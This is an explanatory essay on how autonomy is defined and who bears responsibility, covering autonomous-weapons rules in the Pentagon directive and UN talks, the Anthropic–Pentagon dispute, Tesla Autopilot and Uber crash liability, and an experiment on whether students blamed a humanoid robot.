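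Neither definition refers to a mind. A program can identify, select and engage a target by comparing a radar pulse with a stored range, as the Harpy does. In the directive, words such as "judgment" and "intentions" describe commanders and operators. The December draft adds that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The tool view assigns responsibility the same way, but the draft's position does not depend on that view's claim that a machine only carries out instructions. The obligations would still apply even if a weapon surprised everyone who built it.

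The main advantage of a capability test is that a state cannot escape it by describing a weapon differently. Under a test of purpose, a manufacturer could sell a drone that searches for its own targets and call the searching a backup function. In August, the ICRC (2026) argued that the July draft's characterization was the foundation for the rest of the text and that states must not narrow it. The disadvantage of a capability test is that capability can be hard to see from outside, and a software update could change it quickly.

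### A drone that waits for permission

Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly run a whole mission but waits for an operator to approve each attack, shows how the two approaches differ.

Under the directive, the Altius seems to be both autonomous and semi-autonomous. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets without an operator, which the Altius reportedly can do. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected, which is how people have reportedly used the Altius. Approval depends more on intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify it outside that exemption, including to drop the consent step.

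Anduril, however, advertises the Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which usually means that the operator supervises and can intervene but need not approve each attack. If the Pentagon intended to use the drone that way, the drone would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need the senior review unless it was used only for defense.

In den Bosch understands the UN text to mean that the operator's consent does not matter if the drone is capable of attacking without it. Whether it is capable depends on how the consent requirement works. If the requirement is only a rule in the manual, or a setting the operator can switch off, the drone can plainly attack without consent. But suppose the software will not release the weapon without a signed command from the operator, and only Anduril can rewrite that software. One government could say that the drone as delivered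 is incapable of attacking alone, and another that it is one update away from doing so. In den Bosch's explanation does not settle which government is right.

If the UN text did cover the Altius, Anduril would face only moderate rules, which makes the text's broad characterization easier to accept. The December draft prohibits only the use of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for human judgment and control, and an operator who properly considers each attack would provide plenty of both.

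### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security gives an example that is difficult under both definitions. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved the formation as a target, but it is unclear whether the drones may search for its tanks one by one.

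The answer should depend on how the drones identify the tanks. If a reconnaissance aircraft has followed each tank since the commander approved the attack and sends the drones its position, the drones are still attacking the targets she selected. If the drones have lost the tanks and are looking for any tank of the same model, they are choosing targets from a class. Under both the directive and in den Bosch's explanation, a commander who specifies only a class has not selected the targets.

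The difference matters because the drones could attack tanks the commander did not select. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, each able to drive at 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes, a tank could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres and an area of about 314 square kilometres. If 15 other tanks of the same model are in that circle, and the drones are equally likely to find any of the 25, the chance that the first tank they attack is one she selected is 10 in 25, or 40 percent. The other tanks may well be lawful targets too, but some could be captured vehicles that her own side is driving.

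Drawing a boundary on the map reduces the error but doesn't remove it. According to in den Bosch, "all tanks inside this square" is still a class from which the program picks. The directive is less clear, because someone could argue that the tanks in a small valley form a discrete group. Software that recognises a tank from earlier images and reports an 80 percent match falls in between, and neither text gives a minimum level of confidence.

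The directive does offer one practical answer, which Just Security does not discuss. Drones that cannot complete the attack as the commander intended must break off or get more input from an operator. Under heavy jamming they could not reach an operator, so they would have to break off and let the tanks escape. An army that found this unacceptable could develop the swarm openly as an autonomous weapon and submit it for senior review. It would also have to decide who is responsible for a mistake. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible if the drones' attack then violated the laws of war.

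### Targeting software as a weapon

The Altius and the swarm carry their own targeting software, but a command system could also select targets for weapons that have none. Suppose a program combines images from 50 reconnaissance drones, picks out 20 vehicles and sends each position to a cheap attack drone that can only fly to coordinates. The attack drones select nothing, so if no person approves the list, the program has selected all 20 targets.

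CSIS argues that the Pentagon directive's definition already depends on what a system does, but that people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles. If they check only the drone, the software that picks its targets could escape the testing and review that the directive requires. CSIS therefore proposes to define an autonomous weapons system as any "agent", including software that commands munitions, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

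This part of the argument is convincing, and the UN draft was already consistent with it, since the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components could easily cover a command program and the drones it directs. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader, since a program that schedules fuel deliveries could lead to a kill by getting a bomber into the air. The narrower definition, which requires the software to select and engage targets, is better.

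Counting software as a weapon would not by itself prevent hurried approval. If the program shows its 20 targets to an officer and she accepts them all, a person has formally selected them, so the system is semi-autonomous. If she has ten minutes, she has 30 seconds for each target, and automation bias makes her likely to accept the list unless something looks obviously wrong.

### Meaningful human control

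Campaigners say a hurried officer lacks "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British campaign group, brought into the debate in 2013. On this view, a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her is not really in control. She also needs reliable information about the target and its surroundings, time to consider it, and a way to stop the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have stopped the attack, but they lacked reliable information about the target and its surroundings.

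Critics usually object that the phrase is too vague to regulate anything. Just Security finds it as ambiguous as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". One government could take it to mean that a person must approve every target, and another that approving an area and a type of target is enough. Both could sign the same treaty and still build different weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in Geneva that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but that states should decide its forms and methods themselves.

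A defender can reply that the laws of war already contain open standards. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no treaty sets a number for "excessive". A fixed rule would also suit some situations badly. Requiring a person to study each target for a minute might be sensible for a drone over a town but fatal for a ship under missile attack.

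Vagueness about how much human judgment a weapon must allow is a bigger problem for a treaty than for the Pentagon's directive. Under the directive, named officials decide whether a particular weapon allows enough judgment, and they can refuse to approve it. No one has that power over sovereign states, so a treaty needs to spell out more of the requirement in its text.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, such as limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also asked states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time and that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Investigators who obtained a drone's mission settings could check them against many of these limits.

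Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the adopted text still describes human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the law. But the text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening it. Losing the reference to traceability could matter a lot, because records of what a weapon did are often the only way to find out who or what selected a target.

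Turkey, where the Kargu-2's manufacturer is based, accepted the text but gave its own interpretation. Its delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop either restriction.

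Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and did not rule out fully autonomous ones in the future. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces operate. When Anthropic did not change its position, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

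The Pentagon had a serious point about who should decide. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight, and commanders would not want to discover a supplier's objections halfway through a war. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its product fails, and companies commonly restrict how customers use their products. A disagreement about contract terms is also not evidence that the supplier is a security risk.

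Permission for "all lawful uses" can also cover autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve them, and because it is a policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking its suppliers. The Pentagon's assurance that it had no plans for such weapons was therefore weaker than a contractual limit, even if it was sincere.

Anthropic's limit also had a weakness, because its meaning depends on what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. A large language model is more likely to help plan attacks from a command post than to steer a small drone. If only the drone counts as the weapon, Claude could compile a target list without breaching the limit. Under CSIS's definition, Claude would breach the limit if the list went to the drones without a person's approval.

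### A new directive within 90 days

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS welcomes the regular reviews because AI is changing quickly. It also argues that caution has a downside, since Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. Just Security says the Pentagon should keep the basic categories but explain how tightly an operator must define a specific target group.

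A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter against a hasty revision (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He noted the memorandum's goal of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and feared that the Pentagon would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Weapons might then kill American troops, allies or local civilians. Gallego added that the United States could lose its bases in another country after an accident, so an enemy might try to trick a weapon into causing one.

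Russia's wartime use of the V2U supports CSIS's worry about falling behind. The wartime Patriot shootdowns support Gallego's worry, because the Army had fielded the system even though tests had exposed some of the faults. An annual review could address either worry, depending on whether officials use it to add lessons from accidents or to remove steps that slow them down.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive, so the 2023 definitions may no longer be in force.

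### Two more years in Geneva

In November the CCW's member states met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria had complained in September that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted states to use the report as the basis for negotiating a binding protocol. It argued that more discussion without that aim would resolve nothing, and joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin.

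Most states appeared to support negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 CCW members, or 55 percent, in favour by September. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to the ICRC. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Russia had argued in September that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does. Turkey had also said that the experts' work should not become a step toward a binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN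 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says leading developers of AI weapons, including Russia and the United States, oppose one because they want fewer constraints.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They may recommend a binding protocol, but states would not be obliged to accept it.

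People described the compromise very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). ABC Color reported an agreement to open formal negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The ICRC's description is more precise than ABC Color's, since CNA reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

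States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate it outside the CCW. After CCW talks failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of governments wrote one outside the convention, where no opponent had a veto. The United States and Russia never joined it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main developers would restrain fewer weapons, but it could set stricter rules for the states that joined, including a more definite standard of human control.

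## Tesla's Autopilot and the Uber test car: who answers for a car that drives itself

Engineers classify self-driving cars much as governments classify autonomous weapons, by what a person still has to do. SAE International, an association that writes engineering standards for vehicles, published the usual six-level scale in 2014.

| Level | Who steers and controls the speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble |
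|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in some conditions | System | Driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System, in some conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

The driving task passes from person to system between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and step in without waiting for an alarm. At Level 3 the person can stop watching but must take over on request. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams until January 2026. At Level 4 the car can stop safely by itself if nobody responds, so the driver's seat can be empty, as in the taxis of the American company Waymo.

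A passenger can't tell the level by watching, because the steering wheel turns by itself in all these cars. The level also depends on where the car is, so the same car might be at Level 4 on certain motorways and Level 2 in town.

### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. In the 2019 Model S, its two main parts were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which kept a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and stop at stop signs. A driver who ignored repeated warnings to pay attention got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot, but could get it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then into Drive.

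The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the software let people turn it on when driving on two-lane country roads.

One Tesla commercial stated that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Parts of the commercial were staged, and a Tesla crashed during filming. In a 2017 talk, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, predicted that in about two years Tesla owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out this evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

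### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 while Autosteer kept steering. The dashboard displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

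The road ended at a T-junction. The car went through the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

While McGee was looking for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, giving only a visual alert, and the car recorded no reason for the shutdown. According to the manual, the collision warning system monitored up to 525 feet ahead, which is almost six seconds of driving at 62 miles per hour. If McGee had looked up, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds before reaching it.

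Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the collision. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* quotes a Tesla statement that the case "was never about Autopilot", since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' own experts agreed that he might have crashed even without Autopilot, and that blocking it on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the automatic emergency brakes should have activated.

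The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot in a way that invited misuse and had not warned drivers properly. Tesla let people use it where its own manual said they shouldn't. The company also had data showing that McGee was a careless user. In three months he had collected 23 strikeouts, often less than ten minutes apart, and he was one warning chime away from another strikeout when he crashed. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

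The evidence that advertising misled McGee is mixed. Nothing showed that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's predictions, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified that he expected the car to avoid collisions and stop for a parked vehicle.

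McGee's beliefs are less contradictory than they look, because a driver can accept that driving is his job and still count on the car to catch his mistakes. He can feel safe picking up a phone without thinking that the car has a mind, or even that it can drive itself.

Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, especially as he had expected Autopilot to prevent the crash. She added that the warnings might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

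Earlier plaintiffs had done worse. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. This probably made Tesla's warnings a weaker defense, because Benavides Leon and Angulo had never bought the car, read a manual or agreed to supervise it.

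### A third of the fault

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury set compensatory damages, which make up for the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla owed its share of that sum plus $200 million in punitive damages:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

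McGee was not a defendant. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*.

The two sides also disagree about a limit on the punitive damages. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* describes a pretrial agreement that capped them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share of those damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the whole $129 million, or $387 million, so the cap would make no difference.

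Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued in its motion (Tesla, 2025) that the car was not defective, that it had given extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the crash. It also objected to evidence the jury had heard about Musk's statements and missing data. The plaintiffs had hired a forensic expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, according to Industrial Equipment News' *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash*. As with drones, the party that holds the logs has a large advantage in any argument about who or what was in control.

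In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the company and warned that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to develop safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Liability could do both if, for instance, it led carmakers to delay releasing a feature and to block its use on unsuitable roads.

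The jury's division of fault may not be final. Tesla's appeal was still pending in early November 2026, when the company again urged the court to throw out the verdict and blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, pursued Tesla over its advertising rather than a crash. From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website. It also said there that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then, and the DMV said in December 2025 that they still couldn't.

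An administrative judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law. In the ruling, quoted by Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla could continue manufacturing, and would lose its dealer licence for a month only if it did not stop using "Autopilot" within 60 days.

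According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla complied and had dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing by 17 February 2026. It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla also sued to reverse the decision and regain the right to use the old names. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes the company's argument that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it did not make the car autonomous. This is a reasonable point about what buyers had read, but McGee's testimony suggests that drivers can know the car is not self-driving and still rely on it, as he did.

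Car buyers who sued over similar claims have had more difficulty. In October 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, stopped a group of them from suing together. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that it did so because nothing proved they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The DMV could base its case on the advertisements themselves.

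### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was meant to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped. Because the software was still under development, a safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected the pedestrian.

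| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
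| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the way it predicted movement was also a problem. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the program discarded the earlier positions and started again.

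If an object is six metres from the car's lane, then four, then two, the three measurements together show that it will soon be in the way. The latest measurement alone doesn't show whether it is moving. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept losing the record of her earlier positions.

The error delayed the software's prediction of a collision until the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually, at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The test car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres from it when the software predicted the collision, with 1.2 seconds left.

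Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

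The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with this system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

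This design gap arose because the designers had not allowed for jaywalkers, although people predictably cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber fixed it with fairly ordinary software changes. The new version kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and braked hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

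### The safety driver

The safety driver was looking down for most of the last six seconds. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Over the whole trip, she looked toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Fortune reports that she was watching a video. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records show that she didn't touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

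The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the Uber driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. Other contributing factors included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

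Uber had made inattention more likely. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, kept two. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Like the Patriot crews, who were prone to automation bias, she was employed mostly to watch a machine work properly.

Arizona prosecuted only the safety driver of the Uber test car. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

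### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots lost control.

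The Uber case fits this description in how the blame fell. The company wrote the software, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second person from the car, yet only its employee got a criminal record. The description fits less well because she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, and company rules required her to be ready to. It was reasonable to blame her for looking away. Elish's idea is more useful for explaining why the company's decisions months earlier had no comparable consequence. Uber was not charged, but that does not show it was blameless, because a crime is harder to prove than carelessness.

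The Tesla verdict does not fit Elish's account well. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault, but he had far more control than the operators Elish describes. He chose the speed, kept his foot on the accelerator and had restarted Autopilot after earlier strikeouts. The verdict also did not protect Tesla, which received a third of the fault and owes $243 million of the $329 million the jury awarded, or 74 percent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the result as a warning that "blame the driver" may not persuade juries.

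If Tesla wins its appeal on the ground that McGee was the sole cause, the outcome will look more like a moral crumple zone, though not a pure case, because he was driving badly. The stronger criticism of Tesla is that it gave McGee the job of supervising, had 23 recorded signs that he wasn't doing it, and let him carry on.

### A traffic stop with no driver

A Level 4 taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to blame, so even a minor traffic offence is awkward to handle. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found no one at the wheel. They told Waymo about the error and let the car go without a ticket. The department explained on Facebook that its citation books had no box for "robot". Waymo said it was looking into the incident and that its system was designed to follow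 the rules of the road.

California had passed a law for such cases in 2024, but the relevant part did not take effect until July 2026. Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV issues the permits that driverless cars need and can restrict or suspend them.

A report to a regulator may also be more useful than a fine. A traffic ticket is meant to change how one person drives, but a software error can recur in every car that runs the same version. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped school buses, including several after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle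 safety, had opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which for driverless cars can simply mean updating their software.

Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the automated driving system is the operator for the purpose of traffic offences, whether or not that owner is in the car. This rule is easy to apply to a taxi company that runs its own cars and software. If people start buying their own driverless cars, courts may have to decide whether the system's owner is the buyer or the company that writes and updates the software.

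## A robot that withholds a prize: experiments on whether people blame machines

Courts and regulators decide which people or companies are responsible for what a self-driving car does, but someone harmed by a machine may also blame the machine. A team led by Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, tested this by having a humanoid robot deny students a $20 prize they had won. The team's paper, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), has become a standard reference on whether people blame robots.

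### A rigged game

Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a robot from the Japanese laboratory ATR. A hidden operator controlled its speech and movement, but as far as the students knew, it was working by itself. According to the script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), before the game began, the operator had Robovie offer to shake the student's hand, talk about a bonsai tree and compliment the student's shoes. An experimenter also contradicted the robot about where bonsai trees came from, then admitted that it was right.

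The student then had two minutes to find at least seven of 20 listed items around the room while Robovie kept score. Kahn and colleagues had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven. The experimenter left the room, and at the end the operator announced through the robot that the student had found only five.

The operator also had scripted replies to objections. If a student insisted on having won, the reply was "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." If a student asked for the experimenter, the operator said there was no need, because "I am the one responsible." Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). A second experimenter eventually interrupted, and the first one interviewed the student for 50 minutes.

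A person controlled Robovie, as with NEO in Expert Mode, and followed the researchers' script, so the robot had less operational autonomy than a Roomba. Yet one student said of the robot's verdict, "It wasn't like someone told him to do that. He did that himself." The experiment shows how people judge a robot that seems to act alone, whether or not it does.

### More than a vending machine, less than a person

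Of the 40 students, 26 (65 percent) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, a category that includes those who blamed the robot only slightly. With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 78 percent. Few of the students can have talked at length with a machine in 2012, and people who use chatbots every day might judge Robovie more harshly or more leniently.

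The interviewers also asked about a person who did what Robovie had done, and about a vending machine that failed to give change. Students rated how responsible and how accountable each was on scales from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). They held Robovie less accountable than the person but more accountable than the vending machine.

The vending machine is a useful comparison because it also costs someone money. If "accountable" meant only that a thing had caused a loss, the two machines should have scored about the same. But Robovie differed from a vending machine in several ways: it had a roughly human shape, talked, seemed to act without instructions, and was refereeing a game, and the operator had claimed responsibility in its name. The experiment cannot show which of these differences raised the blame. To find out, researchers would have to change them one at a time, for instance by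 letting some students see the operator or by giving the same verdict on a screen.

Apparent autonomy may help explain why people blame machines. Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes an article by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues. They argue that people are more likely to hold a machine morally responsible if it has, or seems to have, certain capacities, including the ability to act without human input. Even a Roomba has that ability, which is roughly operational autonomy. If Bigman and his colleagues are right, people treat acting without human input as a sign of the self-government that moral responsibility normally requires.

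### What the students thought was in there

The interviewers asked whether Robovie could think, feel and be a friend, among other things. Ackerman reports several of the results in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. The student counts in the table are calculated from his percentages.

| What students said about Robovie | Share | Students out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It could think, be a friend and be forgiven | About 75% | About 30 |
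| It was accountable to some degree | 65% | 26 |
| It was conscious | 50% | 20 |
| It had emotions | About 30% | About 12 |

Of the 26 students who held the robot accountable, at least 14, or more than half, did so without thinking it had emotions, because only about 12 students thought it did. By the same reasoning, at least six blamed it without calling it conscious. But all 26 may have thought it could think, since about 30 students did.

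A study published five years earlier helps explain this pattern. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people judge minds on one scale, from less mind to more, or on several. They used 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man and woman, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs on one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. About 2,000 people completed 2,399 surveys.

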